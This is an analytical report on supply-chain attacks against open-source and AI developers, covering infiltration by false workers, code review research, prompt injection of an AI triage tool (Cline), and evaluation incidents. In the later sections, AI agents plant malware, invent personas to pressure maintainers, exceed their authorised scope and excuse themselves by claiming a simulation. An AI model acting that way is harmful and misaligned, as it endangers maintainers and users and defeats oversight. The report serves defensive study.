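The revenue comes to about $50,000 per company, which looks more like wages than the proceeds of a large theft, but some workers have taken more than wages. The Justice Department said in an earlier announcement that North Korean workers had gained access to employers' sensitive information, including export-controlled US military technology, and had stolen some of it. Others took more than $900,000 in virtual currency from a blockchain company in Atlanta that had hired them. The department's later release, *Two US Nationals Sentenced*, adds that such workers have copied proprietary data and extorted their employers.

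The scheme resembles earned-trust infiltration in that the worker uses a false identity, does useful work and can later abuse the resulting access. But whoever ran Tan had to fund more than two years of unpaid labour, whereas a fraudulent employee earns a salary while waiting. The employer also provides a computer and access to its code soon after hiring.

The people involved also face less risk than it first appears, because a fraudulent worker reported to the police may be in a country that won't extradite them. The two people sentenced in April were Americans who had helped the workers. In another set of cases, the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas connected with helpers in the United States and Ukraine. Prosecutions like these make it harder to find the accomplices the schemes need to make a worker abroad appear to be at home in the United States.

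South Korean authorities have now disclosed a case of this kind for the first time. Park (2026), in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, reports that police are investigating a suspected North Korean who got a job at a private company in 2025 under a false identity and reportedly did development work there. The police are tracing payments to find out whether an organised group was involved, whereas an investigation of Tan had no payroll records to start from. If the suspicion is correct, a company failed to recognise a North Korean applicant in the country that perhaps has the most reason to watch for them.

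It is unclear how many of the employers were AI developers, because the Justice Department tends to describe victims by their location and line of business instead of naming them. The scheme reached over 100 companies, and some may well have been building AI products, but that is a guess based on how many companies now do so. AI developers are attractive to these workers because they pay well and have secrets worth stealing.

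The announcements emphasise money, stolen data and extortion. An operation run mainly for salaries has a reason not to sabotage its employer's software, since discovery would end the income. But a government with other aims could use the same access. According to Google and Amazon, North Korean groups were also behind the axios compromise, so the country has people who know how to use a position in the software supply chain.

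### How much protection employment gives

A private codebase blocks much of what worked against xz. A stranger cannot volunteer for chores or build a track record under a username. Complaints from accounts like Jigar Kumar's would achieve little, because a company does not promote engineers when people on a mailing list ask it to. Managers can also change someone's duties or cut off their access in minutes, and nobody has to feel guilty about refusing unpaid help.

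At the industry meeting, one participant proposed a penalty for malicious commits to deter attackers. Companies also have legal liability as a deterrent, since an employee who sabotages a product can lose their career, savings and possibly their freedom. Most people who work under their real name and have family nearby will take that risk seriously. The deterrent is much weaker for a remote worker using a stolen identity, and weakest if that worker is employed by a government.

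One reason not to rely on employment as a safeguard is that hiring checks can fail. More than 100 companies accepted workers with stolen identities in the scheme that led to the April sentences. Even if an AI developer had much better checks, which stopped 95% of such applicants, a group that applied under 80 identities would still expect to place four people. Rapid hiring makes this easier because interviewers have less time for each candidate. Using contractors also makes it easier, because another company may have screened them. Meeting every new employee in person would stop many of these applicants, but it would also exclude some honest people who can only work remotely.

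Employees often have broad access once they are hired. The TanStack malware reached the computers of two OpenAI employees, and either employee could presumably have taken the company's signing certificates without any malware. vLLM, by contrast, gives candidates write access only after they have shown months of good work.

A company can require a second person to approve each change, whether a new or senior employee wrote it. The xAI incident shows that such a rule can exist without being enforced. In open source, approvals and merges are usually public, so outsiders can sometimes see when a project ignores its own rules. Few outsiders look, though, and one participant in the government summit said that no one is really reviewing open-source code. Still, an outsider who becomes suspicious of an open-source project can investigate it, whereas only xAI could find out who had changed Grok's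 prompt.

On balance, employment gives good protection against anonymous criminals but much less against a state willing to place or recruit people. Recruitment may be the harder problem. Someone who has worked honestly at an AI developer for three years, and then accepts money or gives in to threats, has a real name, a real record and the trust of colleagues. Securelist's analysts raised the same possibility about Tan. A closer check on applicants would not catch such an employee, because there was nothing to find when the company hired them.

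For public AI projects, an attacker could follow Tan's example much more closely. PyTorch and vLLM have more maintainers than xz had and appoint them by vote, so the attacker would have to convince several experts instead of one exhausted volunteer. But anyone can still contribute, and neither project's published rules require maintainers to prove their identity. Commercial developers that use PyTorch or vLLM also depend on those appointments, however carefully they screen their own staff.

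## What code review catches, by people and by AI tools

An attacker who followed Tan's example at PyTorch or vLLM would still need other maintainers to let a harmful change through. The protection this gives depends on how often reviewers notice that a change is wrong and how often they realise that the error is deliberate.

### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer judges a pull request from the changed lines, the contributor's description, the results of automated tests and the contributor's past work. The changed lines may look correct but be dangerous in combination with code elsewhere. The description is only the contributor's account. The tests cover only what the program's developers thought to check, and developers rarely think to check for a backdoor.

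A contributor's record can help reviewers judge intent, but it can also falsely reassure them. At the industry meeting described by Lin and colleagues, one participant said that a single commit reveals little about its author's intent, and that the author's full commit history reveals more. But anyone who looked up Tan's record would have found hundreds of useful changes. Other participants said they assume that any commit could be malicious, whoever wrote it. Even then, reviewers may not be able to tell what the author intended, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake.

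Some changes are hard to review. A change to a binary file, such as an image or a compiled program, can't be shown as a readable comparison of old and new. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough review of such changes as nearly impossible. Generated files may be readable but thousands of lines long, and most reviewers will trust the tool that generated them. A new dependency may add only one line to the pull request, while its code is in another project. Reviewers also don't see the released archive, where Tan put the last part of the xz backdoor.

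Yan and colleagues used a language model to look for weaknesses in how projects review code. Their system checks how often people add code without a pull request, merge changes that nobody has reviewed, or write descriptions that don't match what they changed. It also estimates how much work people did before a project promoted them. Across 66 important packages in Debian, weaknesses in review and promotion were the most common kind of exposure. An attacker might succeed by exploiting these weaknesses, but finding them doesn't show that anyone has. The researchers designed the system with xz in mind, so its warnings about xz are weak evidence that it would identify the next target.

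In *Anomalicious*, Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues look for suspicious commits using commit logs and other information about the repository instead of the code. This could flag a change that a reviewer cannot read, but someone would still have to find out whether the change was harmful.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested the reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them. Anyone can send a patch to the kernel's public mailing lists, where developers review it. Wu and Lu called their patches "hypocrite commits" because each would appear to fix a small fault while introducing a more serious one.

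Wu and Lu (2020) describe the design of their study in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They first examined 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs. They then found three real minor faults in Linux and wrote a flawed fix for each, changing fewer than five lines. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one. The flawed versions would exist only in emails.

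The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, later used the public emails to reconstruct what had happened. It identified five patches, which the researchers had sent under two false names, one of them James Bond. *Statement from UMN Computer Science & Engineering* (Lu, 2021) confirmed the board's findings with one small addition.

| Date sent (UTC) | What the patch was | First reply | Outcome |
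|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | A genuine but incomplete fix, sent under a false name by accident | None | Ignored, because developers had learned that the name was false |
| 9 August | Flawed | 7 hours | Rejected as invalid |
| 21 August | Meant to be flawed, but correct | 7 days | Accepted |
| 21 August | Flawed | 4½ hours | Reviewer found it incorrect and suggested changes |
| 21 August | Flawed | 6 days | Maintainer found it incorrect and suggested changes |

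The maintainers accepted only one patch. The researchers had meant it to be harmful, but it wasn't, because they had misunderstood that part of the kernel. The board concluded that Linux's review process had worked as intended.

The programme committee of the conference that had accepted the researchers' paper was less sure. In its statement (IEEE S&P, 2021), it noted that the developers rejected the three flawed patches for various reasons, "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". Both bodies could be right, because a reviewer can reject a patch for an ordinary mistake without noticing that the patch would also have opened a security hole. This keeps one bad patch out, but a more careful attacker would correct the mistake and try again.

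Three patches are also too few to show how good the reviewers were. If reviewers missed 40% of such patches, they would still catch three in a row about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The committee found that the paper's description of the experiment was ambiguous and in places misleading, and that the results did not support its main claims.

The emails better show whether reviewers recognise deception. In two of the three cases, they apparently took the sender for a beginner. One reviewer explained how to correct the patch, and the sender ignored the advice. The board found this especially hurtful because reviewers' time is the project's scarcest resource. Some developers had realised early on that "James Bond" was a false name, yet on 27 August another maintainer patiently corrected a patch from the same account. The warning apparently hadn't reached everyone in a project as large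 as Linux.

### Objections, withdrawal and the audit

Lu shared the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and other researchers quickly objected. Several of them wrote to the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, arguing that the study had experimented on developers. Wu and Lu had not asked the reviewers for consent. They applied to their university's ethics board only after the criticism began, and the board decided that the study was not research on human subjects.

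The conference had also missed the problem. Its four reviewers put the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and nobody followed up when one of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern. The committee later concluded that the ethics board had received too little detail about the experiment. The committee also objected to the deception, the failure to debrief participants and the risk of putting bugs in critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project could have taught researchers at least as much, with far less potential for harm.

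Some programmers thought the outrage was excessive. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that somebody senior authorises those tests and that employees have probably agreed to them as a condition of employment. The reply is convincing and suggests a better experiment, in which a few project leaders give permission and the reviewers don't know which patches are fake. The reader who defended the study was more persuasive in arguing that a real attacker would not publish a paper afterwards, so the project might never find out about the attack.

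The dispute resumed in April 2021, when the same research group sent more poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment and asked developers to reject everything from the university. The university said the new patches were bad but sent in good faith. The group had already deceived maintainers once, and Kroah-Hartman could not tell incompetence from malice by reading the code, though probably no one could have.

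The group apologised on 24 April in *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021) and withdrew the paper two days later. In the withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they should have worked with community leaders beforehand and that they did not want the study to become a model for others.

Meanwhile, kernel developers re-examined 435 commits, most of them bug fixes that maintainers had accepted from the university's researchers since 2018. Of these, 349 were correct. Another 39 needed to be removed or repaired, apparently including the one correct patch sent under a false name. Other developers had already fixed 25 more, and one author asked the project to remove an incorrect commit. The remaining 21 no longer mattered or were older than the research group. The board thanked 85 developers for helping with the review, as a reader noted on LWN.

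About 64 of the 435 commits, or 15%, were wrong when maintainers accepted them. The share of bad patches that reviewers miss is unknown, because nobody counted the bad patches they rejected, and many of the errors may have been trivial. Still, the audit is better evidence about review than the three hypocrite commits are. The contributors were trying to write correct code and the reviewers worked on one of the most closely watched projects in open source, yet about 38 errors remained when the audit began. An attacker whose harmful change resembles one of those errors has a reasonable chance of getting it accepted, and can plausibly call it a mistake if someone finds it.

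### How often developers notice planted flaws

Controlled experiments come closer to measuring what reviewers miss, because the researchers know where the flaw is. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. Of these people, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. The change failed to check user input, a common and well-understood weakness.

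The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions. In one, a mistake that programming textbooks often warn about could let an outsider tamper with a database query. In the other, a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. Both mistakes were visible in the code on the screen. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug to check whether participants were making an effort, and did not say at first that the study was about security.

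After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) missed it even after the warning. Participants found the textbook flaw much more often than the negative-number flaw, though the underlying mistake was the same. They seem to have relied more on recognising a familiar attack than on working out what the code would allow.

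In a later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether better instructions would help. The 150 participants were given a change with two planted vulnerabilities, an error message that revealed sensitive information and the use of weak encryption. One group received no special instructions, and another had to look for security problems. Two further groups also had to look for security problems but were given a checklist, either a general one or one tailored to the flaws in the change.

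Asking people to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. That is a large effect for a single request, whether the figure is a ratio of probabilities or of odds. If it is a ratio of probabilities, at most one in eight people found a vulnerability without being asked to look. If it is a ratio of odds, which researchers often report in this kind of analysis, that share could have been higher. For example, an increase from 20% to 67% multiplies the odds by eight.

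The checklists added no significant benefit, even when they matched the flaws in the code. Perhaps the request had already made reviewers think about security, which is most of what a checklist can do.

These results probably don't carry over exactly to a project like vLLM. Its maintainers know their code far better than the participants knew the holiday program, and will spot things that a stranger would miss. But the participants had only one short change to read, with no others waiting for review. The researchers also put ordinary flaws in plain view, whereas an attacker can choose which flaw to introduce and when. Real reviewers might miss more or less than 41%, but the experiment is good evidence that experienced programmers often miss flaws that experts consider easy.

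The research on real projects that Braz and colleagues summarise in the 2021 paper is mixed. One study of more than 3,000 open-source projects concluded that code review reduces security bugs. Several studies found that code was safer when more people reviewed it, but one of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, found otherwise. In another study of Chromium, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. That fits the later experiment's result that reviewers find few security problems partly because they are usually looking for something else.

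### A longer queue

Maintainers also have more to review now. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published in October 2026, reports that 59% of maintainers have seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests, and 31% in large projects, were "AI slop", meaning low-quality submissions made with AI.

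The survey had 234 respondents (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). They gave impressions rather than counts, and a maintainer who has just closed five useless pull requests may well overestimate the total. Slop is not malicious, but it takes up the time and patience that reviewers need to notice malicious contributions.

Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. The code often looks clean but doesn't fit the project's design or lacks proper tests. Reviewers can no longer treat tidy code as a small sign that its author took care, which helps both careless contributors and attackers.

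Developers who use AI also said that it cuts the time they spend on reviews by more than 40%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints about delays. If each review takes 40% less time, a project that receives two-thirds more submissions spends as much time on reviews as before. If submissions grow by more than that, either the queue grows or each submission gets less attention. A maintainer with ten hours a week has 15 minutes for each of 40 pull requests, or seven and a half for each of 80. Whoever ran the Jia Tan persona apparently needed invented users to put Collin under pressure. Large projects now face some of that pressure without an attacker, and burnout has become their maintainers' main worry.

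When maintainers check AI-assisted code, they mostly either trust contributors they know or read the code themselves. About a quarter have no check at all. Trusting known contributors is a sensible way to save time, but it would not have stopped Tan. Roughly one project in three formally permits contributions made with AI and one in ten forbids them, according to Zorz, but these rules depend on contributors being honest about using AI, and about one in five never mention it. Six in ten contributors say they read and test all the code an AI tool writes for them before submitting it, though they probably overstate how careful they are.

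Companies have a similar problem with their private code. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in February 2026 that coding agents were writing about half of Google's code, which its engineers then reviewed. The share has probably risen since. If the engineer who asked an agent for a change is also its only reader, one person has looked at the code, whereas before both an author and a reviewer would have.

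### AI tools as reviewers

Many maintainers have responded by using AI themselves. Three in four use it to help vet submissions, according to Zorz, usually to summarise a change or look for logical errors. But in a survey of contributors to cloud software projects, CNCF (2026) found that only roughly 10% had built AI into the automation their projects use to review pull requests and sort incoming reports. Most maintainers who use AI therefore seem to use it for advice.

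Unlike human reviewers, AI tools don't get tired or feel guilty about a backlog, and they will examine the hundredth change of the day as thoroughly as the first. A project can also tell a tool to look for security problems in every change. The same instruction made a great difference to human reviewers in a study by Braz and colleagues, but few people could stay suspicious through thousands of harmless changes.

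AI-assisted security work has improved quickly. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said worthless AI-generated vulnerability reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 he said these had stopped and curl was receiving more and more very good reports, almost all prepared with AI's help. Those reports concern flaws in existing code, and the people who send them have usually chosen what to investigate. A tool that screens every pull request, by contrast, has to handle many more harmless cases.

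Suppose a project receives 5,000 pull requests a year, one of which is malicious, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of malicious changes and 2% of harmless ones. It will probably catch the attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week, which maintainers could investigate properly. A tool with the same detection rate that flagged 10% of harmless changes would raise about 500 false alarms, or ten a week. A busy maintainer might soon start dismissing its alarms unread, making it much less likely to stop the attack.

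Text in a submission can also influence what an AI reviewer concludes or does, because the language model receives it along with the project's instructions. Human reviewers share this weakness only in part. It is especially dangerous if the AI tool can do more than comment.

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding agent, on npm. The project used an AI tool to sort reports from the public, and an outsider's text apparently influenced the tool in a way that exposed the project's publishing credentials. No maintainer had approved the release or talked with the attacker. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers without asking them. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the damage was small compared with the theft of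 credentials through axios or LiteLLM, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute something much worse.

Persuading people took the other attackers much longer. Tan worked on xz for about 14 months before merging changes directly, and the attackers who deceived Saayman spent two weeks gaining his confidence. During that time, the target can become suspicious, ask a colleague or lose interest. A failed attempt can also count against the attacker later, as it did when kernel developers ignored a patch because they had already recognized the name James Bond as fake. An AI tool can respond within minutes, and the attacker doesn't need to build rapport with it. It may also assess each submission separately, with no memory of earlier attempts unless its developers have provided one.

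That doesn't make AI reviewers worse than people overall. Kumar and Ens wore Collin down with two months of complaints, which would not have worn down a program. An attacker also gains much less by misleading a tool that can only leave comments for a maintainer than by misleading one like Cline's. The maintainer can still notice the problem if they read the change itself and not just the tool's summary.

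### When two reviewers miss the same things

A second reviewer, whether a person or an AI tool, helps only by catching malicious changes that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of malicious changes, close to the share of people who missed the flaw in the 2021 experiment. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16% of the changes (40% of 40%), but that share stays at 40% if they miss exactly the same ones.

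Most real pairs of reviewers probably share some blind spots but not all. Suppose a quarter of malicious changes are in places neither reviewer looks, such as a binary file or a released archive, and each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the rest. Each then misses 40% in total. Together they miss all of the first quarter and 4% of the remaining three-quarters, or 28% of the total. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower this only to about 26%, whereas three fully independent reviewers who each missed 40% would together miss about 6%.

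Even 28% may be optimistic, because attackers don't choose their changes at random. An attacker who knows what reviewers tend to overlook will make that kind of change. The attacker who altered Amazon Q's extension avoided review altogether, as did those who published malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM. More reviewers would not have helped in those cases, because there was no pull request to read.

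Two people can share blind spots because they learned from the same textbooks or work on the same part of a program. A reviewer may also read a change less carefully after seeing that a respected colleague has approved it, so requiring two approvals doesn't guarantee two independent judgements. Two copies of the same AI model are likely to be even more alike than two people. If one model both writes and reviews a change, it may miss a mistake in review for the same reason that it made the mistake.

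A person and an AI tool may make a better pair. The tool can read a long generated file that a person would skip, and the person may know that a contributor has never worked on that part of the project or has been unusually insistent about a deadline. If they miss mostly different changes, together they could do better than 16%. But a maintainer who approves whatever the tool recommends will miss everything the tool misses.

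## AI agents that pose as contributors

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted malware to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to merge it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, was running the agent in an exercise. AISI had not told the agent to contact the project, which had no connection with the exercise.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent works on its own to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The test compared a new range with an existing one over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

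### From a simulated network to a real maintainer

One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for much of this activity. Its run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's Socket article *UK Cyber Test*. The agent searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network and found a real repository whose name matched one of them. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record on the agent's own machine. The agent concluded from these coincidences that a computer inside the range would automatically download the developer's software, so malicious code in that software would get the agent into the range.

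The Hacker News points out that every step of this reasoning was wrong. If the maintainer had merged the code, it would have infected people who worked on the project or installed it, and the agent would have been no closer to solving the challenge.

The software was myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. The agent studied the maintainer's GitHub activity, created several false identities and opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that after more than 20 internship rejections he had been looking for projects to help with to improve his portfolio.

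The agent replied from its first account that the code was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to say that she had reviewed the update and found nothing wrong. Kumar and Ens had apparently supported Tan in a similar way, but they only complained about delays, whereas "Brandt" had to contradict someone who had read the code. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

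The agent had also tried to get around the review by sending five messages under false names through a file-transfer service, according to Gooding. Two carried malware, and the others urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. Demir also found hidden instructions for AI coding tools that the agent had left in another of the same developer's projects. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent altered the pull request after Demir's warning and said the malicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing.

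### Why the attempt failed

The attack failed at the second step, approval. AISI credits human review and good security practice, and writes in its summary that a human maintainer caught the code. The Reuters interview suggests that the maintainer played a smaller part, making the decision after someone with no role in the project first raised the alarm. That person was there because he needed something to show employers. The maintainer might have noticed the malware anyway, but experienced programmers often miss planted flaws in plain view, and this malware came with a useful fix and an apparent endorsement.

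AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" because the outcome depended on people being vigilant. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. For example, Gooding reports that when Demir, who was exposing the agent, tested the code, the agent briefly gained control inside his isolated environment but obtained no credentials. If he had run the code on his normal desktop, the agent might have taken over his computer. AISI also couldn't establish whether anyone opened the messages that contained malware.

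The agent's haste helped the defenders. It replaced the malicious code with new versions as people objected, and kept pressing the maintainer to merge the change. Demir took it for a human attacker because, he said, "it was clearly lying to me." Tan had spent two years building enough trust that few people would have made a public accusation, and never had to defend the backdoor against one.

AISI noticed the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It had no system for watching the agents' actions as they happened, so it detected the activity through general security monitoring.

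### Open internet access and a faulty task

The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the model providers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous activity. The public doesn't get these models in this form. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

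Some of the tasks were also faulty. SC Media reports that agents on the harder range received the prompt for the easier one. In the two most serious runs, the target the agents needed to attack first was out of bounds under that prompt, so an agent that obeyed it could not finish the exercise. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But it does not think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, because in some runs the agent broke rules even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

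The Hacker News warns against treating the count of 17 actions to two as a comparison of the models, because AISI's report doesn't establish that it tested them under matching conditions. As a rough comparison by run, AISI's totals show that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). Even these figures are hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a single bad run may have caused several others.

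It is unclear whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. AISI found that the agent's written reasoning sometimes suggested that it did and sometimes that it thought everything was part of the exercise. According to the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, AISI's technical report records that the agent stopped itself from attacking PyPI.

### Repeating the situation in a simulation

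AISI's researchers then recreated this situation in a simulation for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model had a difficult security challenge, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack and, usually, a summary of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models generated the responses of the computers, websites and maintainers, so the tested model could do no harm. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and again left the provider's safeguards off.

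OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project in 29% of samples. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in 0%, though GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios. Many attempts stalled when the model ran out of time to create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

In a typical attack, GPT-6 Astra found that part of the target's software had the same name as a real open-source project. It looked up the maintainer, wrote malicious code, created a false identity and used it to submit the code for merging. Nothing in the summary of earlier work had suggested attacking a supplier. Sometimes the model first submitted harmless contributions, as Tan had, but over a few dozen turns. It also posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security warnings, as the Mythos 5 agent had done to Demir.

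The researchers tested whether clearer instructions would help, using the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing. In one added sentence, they told the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious kind of attack fell from 26 of 50 samples (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Because these were the worst scenarios, 52% is not a typical rate, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

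The extra sentence is therefore an excellent precaution for legitimate operators, but not a sufficient one. At an 8% rate, a company that ran 1,000 tasks like these would still see about 80 attacks. The sentence also doesn't protect against an operator who wants the attack to happen, because that operator will leave it out.

In 82% of runs on the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra first asked for permission. Nobody was there to refuse, and the only reply it ever got was an automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that message as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

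### Whether the model recognised the simulation

These results would mean less if GPT-6 Astra had attacked because it had detected that its environment was simulated. The model often discussed whether the environment was real, correctly pointed out some mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes gave those mistakes as a reason for going ahead. It appeared to do this more often than the two older models. Part of the rise from 0% to 29% may therefore reflect a better ability to detect simulations, although Souly and colleagues can't say how much.

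Other evidence suggests that this was not the main reason. Within a single run, the model often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it attacked some targets that it had described as probably real. It also reported faults that didn't exist, in one case calling a string of characters fake because it was 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64. The model seems to have been looking for an excuse rather than trying to work out whether the targets were real. Even in a simulation, it would have been breaking the rules of the exercise it had been given.

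A simulation can't fully settle the question, because any sign the model takes as evidence of a simulation really is evidence of one. Anthropic had already found a case in which Mythos 5 wrongly claimed to be in a simulation.

### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a security exercise in which Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercise. The model found setup instructions for new staff at a fictional company, which included installing a Python package. The package did not exist, so the model published a malicious one under that name on the real PyPI.

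The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's automated scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent got the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to enter more of the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

This agent got much further than the one Demir stopped, without persuading anyone. A registry such as PyPI lets anyone publish under an unused name, with no maintainer approving the code. The agent could therefore start at the third step, release, as the attackers with stolen credentials did at axios and LiteLLM, but it didn't have to steal an account first. This was impersonation because the agent passed its package off as one that the fictional company's staff had been told to trust. Gooding draws a similar contrast between a human reviewer who caught one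 attack and automated scanners that helped the other proceed.

In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the run with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown single pieces of that evidence, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to identify the system as real.

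Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also concedes that it relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. The correction is persuasive, partly because it makes Anthropic's own product look worse. It is also a reason to be sceptical of GPT-6 Astra's statements about simulations.

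When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. In AISI's tests, by contrast, OpenAI's newer models did worse than their predecessor. Because the tests were different, they don't show which company's models are safer, but Anthropic's results show that newer models aren't necessarily more dangerous in this respect.

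Anthropic also found that its new monitoring tools, which block actions as they happen, would have caught the incident. A tool that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because it treated the argument that everything was simulated as valid. Maintainers run a similar risk when they judge a pull request by its description.

Such incidents seem to be rare. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four.

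### The RubyGems packages

In May 2026, RubyGems, the main registry for the programming language Ruby, stopped accepting new users for four days because accounts were flooding it with malicious packages. Security companies couldn't work out the purpose. Many of the packages collected publicly available information from the websites of British local councils.

Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, argued that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author, though the names are weak evidence by themselves because anyone can put those letters in a package name. A detection program classified the packages the researchers tested as entirely AI-generated. The activity also resembled the takeover of a German-language wiki by agents that OpenAI had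 confirmed were its own. Willison, in a commentary with the same title, finds this resemblance the most convincing evidence.

OpenAI confirmed the incident when the researchers published their findings. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying its agents used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information." This apparently happened during a training run. OpenAI said it was in contact with RubyGems and would keep investigating.

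OpenAI's quoted statement establishes whose agents they were and describes what they were working on, but it doesn't address the attempted theft of API keys, which let programs act on a user's behalf. Kitts and colleagues found that some packages had tried to steal users' keys through a previously unreported flaw in RubyGems. They don't know whether any attempt succeeded. Both accounts could be accurate, because an agent with a harmless task can use harmful means, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise. The researchers had only the published packages to examine, while OpenAI has the agents' reasoning and could say much more.

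Agents uploaded the first package on 5 May, more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May, and another 83 on 18 June, a month after RubyGems had reopened registration. According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet, and he considers both possibilities bad.

These agents needed only accounts and didn't try to join anyone's project. They used RubyGems, a registry run for programmers, as a free way to reach the internet. Its security team had to deal with the flood, and genuine newcomers could not register in the meantime.

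### Cheap records and untested trust

An agent can also build a good reputation before it asks for anything. In February 2026, Socket reported on an AI agent that it said was farming reputation among open-source maintainers. Reputation farming means contributing to projects mainly to acquire a record that other people will trust. It doesn't always lead to an attack, since the operator may want customers or publicity, and Demir was contributing to open source partly for his CV. A maintainer who receives a useful correction can't tell from the code whether the contributor has one of these motives or wants commit rights.

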